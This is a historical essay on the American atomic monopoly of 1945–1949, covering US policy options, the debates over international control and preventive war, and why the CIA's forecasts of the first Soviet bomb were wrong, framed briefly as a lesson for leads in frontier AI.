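# The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949: how the lead was used, and what it implies for a lead in frontier AI

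## What the United States held between 1945 and 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. It remained the only country to have tested one until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union carried out its first test, which the Americans named Joe-1, after Joseph Stalin. Historians call these four years the American atomic monopoly. Britain and Canada had both worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, but the historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Washington controlled the weapons by the time they were used in the war.

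A lead is the time between one party reaching a capability and another party reaching it. Most officials assumed that the American lead would end, but they disagreed, often wildly, about when, and about what to do in the meantime. Whether they wasted those years is still debated. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the period for lessons about artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies, partly because it is a rare case of influential people inside a state with a technological monopoly seriously considering giving it up.

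### What a bomb takes

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. Within about a millionth of a second, this chain reaction can release enough energy to destroy a city. Very few materials can sustain such a reaction, and the two that mattered in the 1940s were uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, and plutonium, which hardly exists in nature but can be made from ordinary uranium in a nuclear reactor.

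Uranium-235 and plutonium are both hard to get. Uranium-235 behaves chemically almost exactly like the rest of the uranium around it, so a plant has to separate the two by a very slight difference in weight, over and over, on an enormous scale. Plutonium is a separate element that chemists can extract, but a country first has to build a reactor to make it. The plutonium is spread thinly through the used fuel and mixed with waste too radioactive for people to approach safely, so it has to be extracted by remote control behind heavy shielding. The waste stays that dangerous for a century or more, according to RMI's *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs*. Once a country has the material, it still needs a design that brings the metal together fast enough to explode properly, and an aircraft that can carry a bomb weighing more than four tons.

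The United States pursued both routes at once, and dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. By Gordin's count the whole effort took three and a half years, and no country has since done it faster. Physicists on the project tended to think that the secret of the bomb was the physics, which was not all that difficult. Engineers thought it was the industry, meaning the mines, plants and logistics. The Soviet experience supports the engineers' view of which part was slow. Soviet physicists had started on the theory in the middle of the war, and afterwards a shortage of uranium and a wrecked heavy industry did most to hold the programme back.

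### From Trinity to Joe-1

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, described the Trinity test in a long *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), which put the explosion at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July. The bomb came from the laboratory at Los Alamos, directed by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The news reached President Harry Truman at Potsdam, outside Berlin, where he had gone to meet Stalin, the Soviet dictator and still an ally. Truman had taken office in April, on Franklin Roosevelt's death, and *80 Years with the Bomb* (Preble, 2025) recounts that he had known nothing of the project until then. According to a review in American Scientist, he only hinted to Stalin that the weapon existed.

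American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Within a month Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, urged Truman to approach Moscow directly about controlling the bomb. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace 1996) follows this episode almost day by day. The cabinet argued over his proposal on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, but reached no decision. In December the Soviet government agreed that the new United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy.

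Truman's envoy to that commission was Bernard Baruch, a financier who had served presidents since the First World War. On 14 June 1946 Baruch presented an American plan for international control, which then meant placing atomic energy under an international body with powers of ownership or inspection. Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed banning the bomb first and working out enforcement afterwards. The commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

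In January 1947 a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the American programme from Groves, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Relations with Moscow kept getting worse. In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date of a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, and Truman told the public on 23 September.

### Four things that "monopoly" can mean

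Gordin, who reviewed the American forecasts of these years, thinks many went wrong at the start because nobody defined "having the bomb". It could mean understanding how to make one, running a reactor, setting off a test, owning a stockpile, or being able to hit Chicago. The word "monopoly" is ambiguous in the same way, because it covers at least four things, each of which could end at a different date.

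Take knowledge first. Truman told reporters in the autumn of 1945 that the science was already common property and that the American secret was "the know-how", much like the know-how for building a B-29 bomber. Stimson was less sure that it would stay secret: "the secret will give itself away", he told the cabinet. In any case the Americans did not have it to themselves. Winston Churchill, by then out of office, said in his speech at Fulton, Missouri, in March 1946 that the United States, Britain and Canada shared the knowledge; the archive CVCE (1997) keeps the text. And Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project had passed a good deal of it to Moscow. So when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared in November 1947 that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to be a secret, he was roughly right about knowledge, though his government was still almost two years short of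 a bomb. (It also suited him to have Americans think otherwise.)

A tested bomb is the clearest of the four, since an explosion has an exact date. The usual span of 1945 to 1949 measures only the lead in testing. But a test proves only that a design works. The Trinity device sat on a hundred-foot steel tower and could not have been dropped from an aircraft.

A usable stockpile takes longer to build, and the American one was at first smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. When Baruch made his offer in June 1946, the United States had nine bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*. By the time of Joe-1 it had more than a hundred, and the Soviet Union was only beginning. In numbers of bombs, then, the American defence secretary, Louis Johnson, had good reason to say a few weeks after Truman's announcement that his country still had enough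 of a lead "to be decisive if we continue at our present pace", as quoted in the Grey River Argus' *Atomic War Precautions in U.S.A* (1949).

American bombers of the 1940s could not reach Soviet industry from the United States, so the first American war plan against the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946, relied on forward bases in Britain, Egypt and India (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). The Soviet Union had the same problem, and the sources seem to disagree about when it solved it. Truman (1951), in *Letter to the Speaker Proposing an Accelerated Civil Defense Program*, told Congress that the country must assume Soviet planes could bomb American cities. Ruane (2023), in *Churchill and the Soviet Union, 1945–55*, writes that at the end of 1953 Soviet bombers had the range to reach Britain but not North America. The two statements may not conflict, because Truman was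 stating an assumption for planners in a letter that asked for $535 million. If Ruane is right, American cities stayed out of practical reach for four years after Joe-1.

### What a leader can do with the time

The holder of a temporary lead can try to prolong it, or trade it for an agreement while it is still worth something. The United States tried to prolong its lead through secrecy, which Congress wrote into law with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, and by buying up uranium abroad. Stimson (1945), in *Memo of Discussion with Truman*, told the new president in April, before anyone had tested a bomb, that whether to share the weapon and on what terms would become a primary question of foreign policy.

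The leader can also threaten, openly or by implication. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, expected that having the bomb "in his hip pocket" would help him in dealing with the Soviets, even if he never mentioned it. The leader can arm, turning a working design into a stock of weapons, with crews to carry them and plans for their use. It can watch for the follower to catch up, which in the 1940s meant finding a way to detect an explosion thousands of miles away. And it can prepare its own population for the day the other side has the weapon too.

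A government can do several of these at once, but they interfere with one another. Stimson criticized Byrnes's approach, arguing that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet suspicion and ruin any chance of a deal. Conversely, Zaidi and Dafoe note that merely discussing international control would have weakened whatever diplomatic leverage the bomb gave, and might have revealed secrets such as the effort to corner the world's uranium. The right mix also depends on how long the lead will last, because negotiations are more urgent for a government that expects a lead of four years than for one that expects twenty.

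### What it would mean to have squandered the lead

A leader squanders a lead by passing over a use of it that was feasible, known at the time and worth the drawbacks. Feasibility depends on the rival's likely response as well as the leader's own means, so an offer that Stalin would have refused however it was worded was not a missed agreement. The use must also have been known at the time, because nobody in 1947 can be blamed for missing an idea that first appeared in a book fifty years later. Even a policy that was feasible and known could have had drawbacks that outweighed the value of the lead.

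Critics have brought the charge in three versions. One, which Chace argues most directly, is that the United States missed a chance at an agreement. Stimson and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, wanted a direct bargain in which the Soviet Union would stop work on its own bomb while the Americans shared what they knew about peaceful atomic energy and promised not to use the bomb in war. Chace thinks that if Truman had followed their advice, the two countries "might well have reached an agreement" that checked the spread of nuclear weapons. Instead the question went to the United Nations, where nobody tried the direct approach. In 1946 Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the related objection that Baruch's plan required the Soviets to reveal their uranium resources and the state of their research, which were all they had to bargain with, before the Americans gave up anything.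 Both objections assume that Stalin might have accepted some agreement.

The opposite accusation is that the United States failed to use the few years in which it could have coerced the Soviet Union or stopped its bomb programme by force. Churchill argued for coercion while there was still time. Ruane reports that in 1947 he told the Canadian prime minister that the United States should give Stalin an ultimatum to accept a democratic settlement in Europe or lose Moscow and other cities to atomic bombs. He said much the same to the American ambassador in London the next year. In public he was vaguer. When he told his party in October 1948 that the West ought "to bring matters to a head", The Spectator (1948) was certain that he did not mean preventive war, a war started to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. His private remarks cast some doubt on that reading, although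 an ultimatum is still a demand that the other side can meet. By March 1949 he was saying that time was limited but that he did not favour "violent or precipitate action" just then, as NZPA-Reuter's *Time Limited Before Showdown With Russia Must Come* reported.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell went further. According to Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, he would have been prepared to carry out the threat, because he thought a one-sided atomic war less terrible than a later one in which both sides had the bomb. He wanted the war to end in a world government, so he too was asking for international control, but by much rougher means. Blackwell is reviewing a book by the political scientist George Quester, who also lists Groves, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard and the air force general Curtis LeMay as advocates of preventive war. Blackwell adds the writer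 James Burnham, who published *The Struggle for the World* in 1947. Two well-known American calls for preventive war came only in 1950, after the Soviet test. General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, recommended it in an interview and lost his post. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, said the country should be willing to accept "even the price of instituting a war" for peace.

All these people were urging action, either immediately or soon. In *Nuclear Monopoly*, Quester asks in retrospect why the United States did not use its monopoly to preserve it, and sets out the case for fighting a war with crude atomic bombs in the 1940s to avoid one with hydrogen bombs later. He does not fully endorse that case. According to Blackwell, he judged that such a war would have been far from a permanent solution.

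The last version of the charge concerns preparation at home, which did not depend on Stalin's cooperation. In March 1949 Truman asked the National Security Resources Board, which advised him on mobilising the country for war, to plan civil defence, including air-raid warning and disaster relief (Truman 1949, *Memorandum to the Chairman, National Security Resources Board*). Time magazine later complained that the board had delayed work on civil defence for seventeen months, which, counting from the memorandum, dates the complaint to the summer of 1950. Cities had been left to improvise. Volunteer planners in St. Louis had proposed sheltering people in the sewers, until the city pointed out that a rainstorm would drown them. The magazine judged that no plan then on paper would have made any American city ready for an atomic attack, even with a week's notice.

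## Estimating when the Soviet Union would have the bomb

Every plan for using the lead depended on a guess about how long it would last. In the autumn of 1945, American guesses ranged from two years to never, according to Gordin, and nobody who made them could observe the Soviet programme directly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and six weeks after the Trinity test.

### Generals, physicists and industrialists

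General Groves gave three different estimates in two months. In late September 1945 he told a War Department meeting that the Soviets could master the science in 3 years, and that the industrial side would take them 5 years with a major effort or 7 to 10 at a peacetime pace. On 9 October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how "all-out" it went. On 29 November he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter". He acknowledged that he might be wrong, but thought it could take them even longer, 40 or 50 years.

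*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) traces much of this confidence to American industrialists. In May 1945 Groves telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Read recalled that workers at an ammonia plant DuPont had built in Moscow "allowed machinery to pound itself to death", and he thought the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". On 1 June the heads of several contractors gave their views to the committee planning post-war atomic policy. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, said that Hanford had taken 27 months and the help of 10,000 to 15,000 other firms, and that the Soviets would need at least four or five years to copy it even with the basic plans. James Rafferty of Union Carbide said they would need ten years to build a plant like his company's, which separated uranium-235 by forcing gas through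 very fine barriers.

Each of these men estimated how long it would take to copy his own plant. But a country needs only one route to a bomb, and the Soviet Union took the plutonium route first, so the relevant estimate was Carpenter's, which was also among the shortest. Groves kept to the longer estimates. In June 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the Americans had sent them the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

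Many physicists had known Soviet colleagues before the war, and they gave shorter estimates. Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviet Union might need six years. In a 1946 article, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz listed what a country would need (a motive, scientists, technology, a starting point and uranium) and concluded that Russia or any of several other countries could build a bomb in five years, or by about 1951. Houghton found even shorter forecasts. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck, a Nobel laureate, had warned Stimson to expect three or four years at most. The chemist Irving Langmuir told the Senate that November that it would take three.

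Gordin describes even the physicists' low estimates as overestimates, but these examples were underestimates. Langmuir's three years ran out nine months before Joe-1, and the Franck committee's four years ran out eleven weeks before it. The guesses varied so widely that some were bound to be close, so the reasons behind them deserve more weight than the dates. Three hundred scientists at Los Alamos gave a good reason in September 1945. They argued that Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb would work, so a follower could skip much of the laboratory work that had slowed the Americans.

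Some physicists' estimates were as wrong as Groves's. Arthur Compton, who had directed the wartime laboratory in Chicago, told a reporter in 1948 that the Soviets needed at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb by 1970. Oppenheimer wrote in a letter in April 1948 that they would not have one "for a long time to come". When he was confronted with the letter at a hearing in 1954, he called this "a bad guess".

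Gordin argues that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a longer wait. Groves knew, as most commentators did not, that a trust under his control had bought up 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. This misled him because uranium had had few uses before the war, so hardly anyone had looked for it, and once governments did look they found plenty. Groves also knew better than anyone how much industrial work the bomb had taken. Physicists who thought mainly about the physics left out this work, which was the hardest part, so they predicted an earlier date that was closer to the right one.

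The obstacles Groves listed really did hold back the Soviet programme, so the physicists were not necessarily better judges of it. Gordin argues that Groves failed to account for Stalin, who could devote an impoverished economy to the bomb regardless of the harm to its people. Groves's own early testimony supports this. He estimated that an all-out effort would take five years, which pointed to the autumn of 1950. That was about a year late, and no worse than the estimate by Bethe and Seitz. His main error, at least in 1945, was misjudging how hard the Soviets would try.

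### The official forecasts

From 1946, the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) produced the national forecast, first for the CIA's short-lived predecessor and then for the CIA. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecast's wording from one ORE paper to the next.

ORE made its first estimate on 31 October 1946, in a single paragraph of a survey of Soviet weapons. It expected the Soviet Union to develop a bomb "to the stage of production at some time between 1950 and 1953", but warned that looking so far ahead was "at best educated guesswork". On 15 December 1947 ORE thought a Soviet bomb doubtful before 1953 and almost certainly impossible before 1951, and added that a "probable date cannot be estimated".

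The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum to Truman dated 6 July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Atomic Energy Commission and the intelligence staffs of the State Department, the army and the air force agreed. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee forecast later that month that the Soviet Union would have a bomb by January 1951. The CIA repeated its two dates in a report issued on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. Its Office of Reports and Estimates gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three weeks after the test.

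The errors are easy to work out if "mid-1950" and "mid-1953" mean 1 July of those years.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Time to that date | Time actually left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 38 to 86 months | 34 months |
| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 | 37 months; 61 months | 20 months |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest; mid-1953 most probable | 24 months; 60 months | Just under 14 months |
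| 23 July 1948 (British) | By January 1951 | 29 months | 13 months |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest; mid-1953 most probable | 10 months; 46 months | 5 days |
| 20 September 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable | 45 months | None |

In July 1948, the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb was more than four times as far away as the actual test, and even its earliest date was nearly twice as far away. Steury remarks that with more analysis the projections became more precise but less accurate, and the estimates fit that description. The earliest date in the 1946 range missed the test by only four months, and the midpoint missed by 28. By 1948 the analysts had replaced the range with a single most probable date, which missed by 46 months.

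Gordin noticed that people tended to predict a Soviet bomb in five years, however much time had passed. In 1945 they meant 1950, and in 1948 they meant 1953. The early official forecasts followed the same pattern. The midpoint of the 1946 range was 62 months away. In December 1947 the start of 1953 was 61 months away, and in July 1948 the most probable date was 60 months away, although twenty months had passed since the first forecast. After that, the CIA kept the same calendar date.

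Vagueness about what "having the bomb" meant helped the five-year estimate persist. Gordin argues that forecasters could repeat "five years" in good conscience while meaning different things by it, and that their apparent agreement then reassured everyone. ORE's first estimate, for example, gave 1950 to 1953 for "the stage of production", which could mean something well beyond a test. It was quite good as a forecast of an arsenal. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified papers on the first Soviet test. The CIA's later estimates cannot be defended this way, because the 1948 memorandum refers plainly to the "first atomic bomb".

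### How the analysts reached mid-1953

The people who followed the Soviet programme for ORE were mostly physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They had hoped to track it through published papers, with some help from secret sources, but Soviet security prevented this. By March 1948 CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. So the analysts based their estimates on the Manhattan Project, the one successful project they knew. Lowenhaupt, a member of the section, explains in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* that engineering officers work out the least time a job could take and then judge how far it is likely to slip.

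A report of 1 June 1947 contains the first half of this calculation. The analysts believed that the Soviets had at best a very small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had needed thirty-one and a half months to get from that reactor to the Trinity test. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the report calls "the absolute lower limit". The analysts later supposed that the pilot reactor had started in the middle or second half of 1947, which moved the earliest date to mid-1950.

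Steury thinks the American timetable was the wrong template, and Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, accuses Groves of a similar mistake, which he calls mirror-imaging: presuming that the Soviets would do everything as the Americans had. But the error in the analysts' earliest date came from starting the timetable too late, not from using it. Lowenhaupt learned afterwards that the first Soviet reactor had started up on Christmas Day 1946. If the analysts had known this and added the American interval between first reactor and first test, they would have arrived at 8 August 1949, three weeks before Joe-1. The closeness of the match is probably partly luck, since the Soviets had help from espionage and were short of uranium, and neither was true of the Americans.

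This accounts for about 10 of the 46 months by which the most probable date was wrong. The other 36 months, from mid-1950 to mid-1953, were an allowance for delays, and uranium was the main reason to expect them.

The analysts thought they could measure the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys of the Soviet Union had found no rich ore. The United States controlled nearly all the ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to work with ore containing 1 or 2 per cent. Western governments were also blocking the sale of equipment for processing it. Steury thinks faith in this blockade probably explains why ORE's forecast slipped to 1953. The CIA also had some direct evidence of trouble, having heard that slow progress was worrying "the highest Soviet authority" in mid-1947.

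Survey figures are a weak basis for a ceiling, though, because they cover only the places where someone has looked. The Soviets were already mining deposits in the Urals of which Western analysts had no direct evidence. Poor ore also slows the work but doesn't prevent it. In July 1948, after talking to geologists again, the CIA told Truman that its earlier figures for Soviet reserves had been too low. It raised its forecast of the Soviet stockpile in 1955 to at most 50 bombs if the first came in 1950, or 20 if it came in 1953. But it kept its estimate of mid-1953 for the first bomb. If the CIA expected a delay because uranium was scarce, its higher estimate of reserves should have shortened that delay.

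German scientists were another clue. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the wartime German project, had gone to the Soviet Union with his team. In 1946 a physicist named Adolf Krebs came back from a job interview there and reported that he had seen Riehl producing uranium on an industrial scale at Elektrostal, a town forty miles east of Moscow. A postmark on one of Riehl's letters home confirmed the place. From this the Americans learned roughly how big the effort was, but little about how far it had got. The analysts thought the lack of good ore cancelled out whatever the Germans, or Soviet spies, had contributed.

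The analysts had better evidence for their last estimate before the test than for any earlier one, but they misread it. A plutonium reactor of the kind then in use needed either very pure graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons. In a covering note of July 1949, eight weeks before the Soviets tested a plutonium bomb, Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that the analysts now had definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, and "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. But Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, had told Stalin in 1946 that he would use graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The analysts kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because they had signs that the Soviets had finished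 a plant for extracting plutonium, though Arneson cautioned that the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, came forward in Berlin with information about the town's former I. G. Farben works. The plant had just begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day, which a truck collected every afternoon for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January the Americans had confirmed that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month. American companies made between three and five tons a year for non-atomic purposes, so the Soviets were ordering at least six times that annual output every month.

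The comparison makes the clue look a little better than it was, because the Americans used magnesium to make their uranium metal and had less need of calcium. The calcium's purity was stronger evidence. When calcium is heated with a uranium compound, it takes up the fluorine or oxygen and leaves uranium metal. Any boron in the calcium ends up in the metal, where it absorbs neutrons and can stop the chain reaction, so calcium for this purpose has to be distilled. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of ordinary calcium for radio tubes, and some 20 tons of calcium alloys for railway bearings. Neither the Americans nor the British could find an industry that needed 30 tons of distilled calcium. In July 1947 a source inside the works supplied papers for three rail cars of calcium addressed to Elektrostal, and by the end of the year a laboratory in Iowa had found that the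 product met American atomic standards.

A ton of calcium is enough for roughly two tons of uranium. The Soviets had also ordered designs for a calcium plant, and Lowenhaupt estimates that its distillation unit would have produced 25 tons of calcium a month, enough for 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal. Yet the analysts thought the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. At the plant's full output, the oxide would have lasted less than a year.

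The June 1947 report noted that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts, but that the known ore could not support a project of that size. It relied on the ore estimate and concluded that the Soviet programme was not going well. Yet the Soviet government had ordered enough calcium for 50 tons of uranium a month, so it presumably expected to have the uranium. Lowenhaupt blames hubris, writing that it did not occur to anyone that the Russians might know what they were doing and that the American figures for their uranium might be too low.

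By mid-1949 the two estimates of the Soviet uranium supply had moved closer together. The stockpile of distilled calcium was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium, while the ore estimate was probably 850 tons and at most 1,320. The analysts settled for assuming one large reactor instead of the two they had inferred from the calcium.

Taking the calcium seriously would only partly have corrected the estimated date. The tonnage was evidence of how big the programme would become, and the estimates of size were not bad, as Lowenhaupt says in their defence. But a better reading of the calcium would have removed the main excuse for the three years of slippage.

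The orders did contain a clue to the timing, however. In November 1946 the Soviets sent Bitterfeld impurity limits based on theory alone, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. The reactor had started up in between, which gave them real measurements. Lowenhaupt's section noticed the change but attributed it to an experiment with a partial reactor model about a tenth of full size. He thinks the section's guesses were running six months late.

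### Whose fault was it?

The CIA abolished ORE in late 1950, not long after the Soviet test. Lowenhaupt attributes ORE's failure to hubris, which fits the Bitterfeld episode well. Steury suggests, more gently, that scientists used to hard data may not have known how to use the "softer" data that comes from secret sources. But the calcium evidence consisted of shipping papers and laboratory analyses. The estimate of Soviet ore was softer, since it rested on a guess about undiscovered deposits. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, blamed that kind of estimate in a memorandum of 29 September 1949. He complained of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant estimates of uranium based entirely on geological reasoning.

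Houghton puts more weight on contempt for Soviet science. Such contempt was certainly common. The physicist Herbert York remembered a joke that the Soviets could not smuggle an atomic bomb into America in a suitcase, because they had yet to perfect the suitcase. Truman doubted that "those Asiatics" would ever build a bomb. This contempt helps to explain Truman's "never" and Groves's estimate of twenty years. It explains ORE's estimate of mid-1953 less well, since the analysts cited ore and equipment as their reasons.

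Houghton's argument is partly indirect, however. American leaders had feared German science, so during the war they let Groves build a single, powerful organisation to watch the German atomic project, and it found that the Germans were far behind. They did not fear Soviet science, so after the war they let that organisation fall apart and spread its people among rival agencies. In Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on Houghton's later book, the three reviewers were not persuaded. They point out that the Americans became sure about Germany only after getting hold of German scientists, which was possible because Allied armies were advancing across Europe. No reorganisation in Washington would have given the Americans the same access to Kurchatov.

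The United States collected little intelligence inside the Soviet Union, where, according to Gordin, it had no agents. But it also missed evidence that was available. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that two RAND Corporation researchers later went through Soviet scientific journals in the Library of Congress and found that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as the American. The journals could not have revealed postwar progress, because the Soviets had stopped publishing on the subject by then. Information about Bitterfeld was plentiful. By 1948 a British source was supplying monthly box-by-box shipping figures, and Lowenhaupt believed that the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the calcium operation as the Russians did.

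The effects of divided agencies and inattention are harder to separate. Machle complained that the CIA's own collectors neglected scientific targets and withheld useful material from the analysts in the name of security. Steury counts about 80 ORE estimates from 1946 to 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. ORE's staff were occupied with the Berlin blockade and the Italian elections, and they correctly judged the larger question, concluding that the Soviets were not about to attack the West. On 9 September 1949, the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause of unusual radioactivity over the North Pacific. Eleven days later ORE, an office of the same agency, repeated that the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. Burr takes this as a sign of how cut off ORE was from scientific intelligence. Secrecy may also have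 played a part, since very few people knew about the system that had detected the debris.

Inattention cannot fully explain the error, because the specialists who worked on Bitterfeld were paying very close attention and still agreed to mid-1953. Thin intelligence collection partly explains why they dated the reactor wrongly. The three years of slippage made up a much larger part of the error, and Machle's diagnosis seems to explain them best: the analysts had evidence against their uranium figures but trusted the figures anyway.

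On 17 October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, "I don't think we were taken by surprise," because the estimate was out by only "a few months". He was measuring from mid-1950, the date his memorandum had called remotely possible. The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the memorandum's other date. Senator Eugene Millikin said the CIA had made a "very bad mis-estimate", while Representative Chet Holifield objected that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries. Holifield had a point about the difficulty of the job. But Hillenkoetter's defence fails even by his own measure, because the Soviets had tested their bomb ten months before the earliest date the CIA thought possible.

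### Did the estimates matter?

Fay (2014) argues in *The only completely safe course* that policymakers were at fault for preparing too little, and that being told they had until 1953 does not excuse them. Estimates are meant to lay out possible outcomes, he says, and a range of 1950 to 1953 gave them plenty to plan with. They relied instead on their preconceptions about how long the monopoly would last, and kept to a strategy suited to a monopoly because that strategy was cheap.

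Truman was told in July 1948 that there was a remote possibility of a Soviet bomb within two years, but he still doubted that it would ever come. The armed services also tended to believe whatever suited them. Gordin notes that the air force, which would deliver America's atomic bombs, favoured early dates for the first Soviet bomb, while the navy, which had reason to fear becoming obsolete, favoured late ones. Both could find data to support their view.

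Arneson wrote that military planners did use the estimates, and that because planners prioritized safety, the forecasts assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably fast. Forecasts of a late Soviet bomb also made delay seem acceptable. In November 1947 Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, reported official opinion that the Soviets were years away, and found that "some of the terrific sense of urgency" of 1945 had gone. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, wrote in a 1949 book that the country had "more breathing time than we once thought".

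The forecast most clearly harmed intelligence work itself. Houghton describes a vicious circle in which a distant date made it seem less urgent to find out more about the Soviet programme, and the lack of information kept the date distant. Elsewhere, the forecast looks more like an excuse for delay than a cause of it. An earlier most probable date might have embarrassed the people who wanted to put off spending money, but they had already ignored the possibility of a Soviet bomb by mid-1950.

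## Trying to make the lead last, and how the Soviet Union caught up

American officials expected a long lead partly because they were working to lengthen it by keeping uranium, information and equipment from the Soviet Union. They began before the war ended. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how American and British forces rounded up Germany's leading atomic scientists, held ten of them near London until after Hiroshima, and bombed the factory in the future Soviet zone that had made Germany's uranium metal. Riehl and his team, who had worked at the factory, still went to the Soviet Union.

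### Buying up the uranium

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy uranium and thorium, which a reactor can turn into bomb material. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), Groves first ran a secret survey to locate the ore. Its staff went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. To hide the cost from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account.

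The richest ore came from the Belgian Congo. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944) sets out the terms of sale. The Trust would buy ore containing 3,440,000 pounds of uranium oxide, and the two governments would then have first refusal on all the ore the Congo produced for another ten years. If they ever used the ore for commercial power, Belgium would have a share in that use.

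The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* contain Groves's December 1945 account of the rest. Brazil had signed an agreement in July. The British had stopped the mining of thorium-bearing sands in the Indian state of Travancore and controlled their export, and the Trust was trying to acquire all of Portugal's uranium. Groves explained that the Trust's policy was "exclusive control of all deposits" wherever they were, and that it planned to mine the best ones as fast as possible. He hoped to exhaust the Congo's deposits in ten years. The committee approved, and Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor as secretary of war, saw no alternative until the powers could reach a wider arrangement.

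Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, told Patterson that the Trust's countries controlled 97 per cent of uranium output. Gordin gives the same figure for the world's known uranium, but Groves's claim was narrower, covering only countries that were already mining. The Trust's countries held only 35 per cent of the big low-grade deposits that a country might develop in ten years or more if it ignored the cost, and the Soviet Union and Argentina held the other 65 per cent. Groves added that nobody could ever control all the world's uranium, and that Soviet ore would probably stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", as Stalin went on to do.

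Groves wanted these findings kept secret even from Americans, who might try to profit from them. But Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy in Washington and a Soviet agent, was passing on some of the Trust's information. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist who ran his country's atomic research, complained openly that the United States had a monopoly on the world's "marketable" uranium, as Time's *Atomic Age Pure Science* reported. So the Soviet government knew it would have to find its own uranium.

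### Secrecy, before and after the fact

The best example of secrecy working comes from 1940, when American scientists chose not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules, recounts that German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers about the atomic nucleus, and concluded that the research had become secret.

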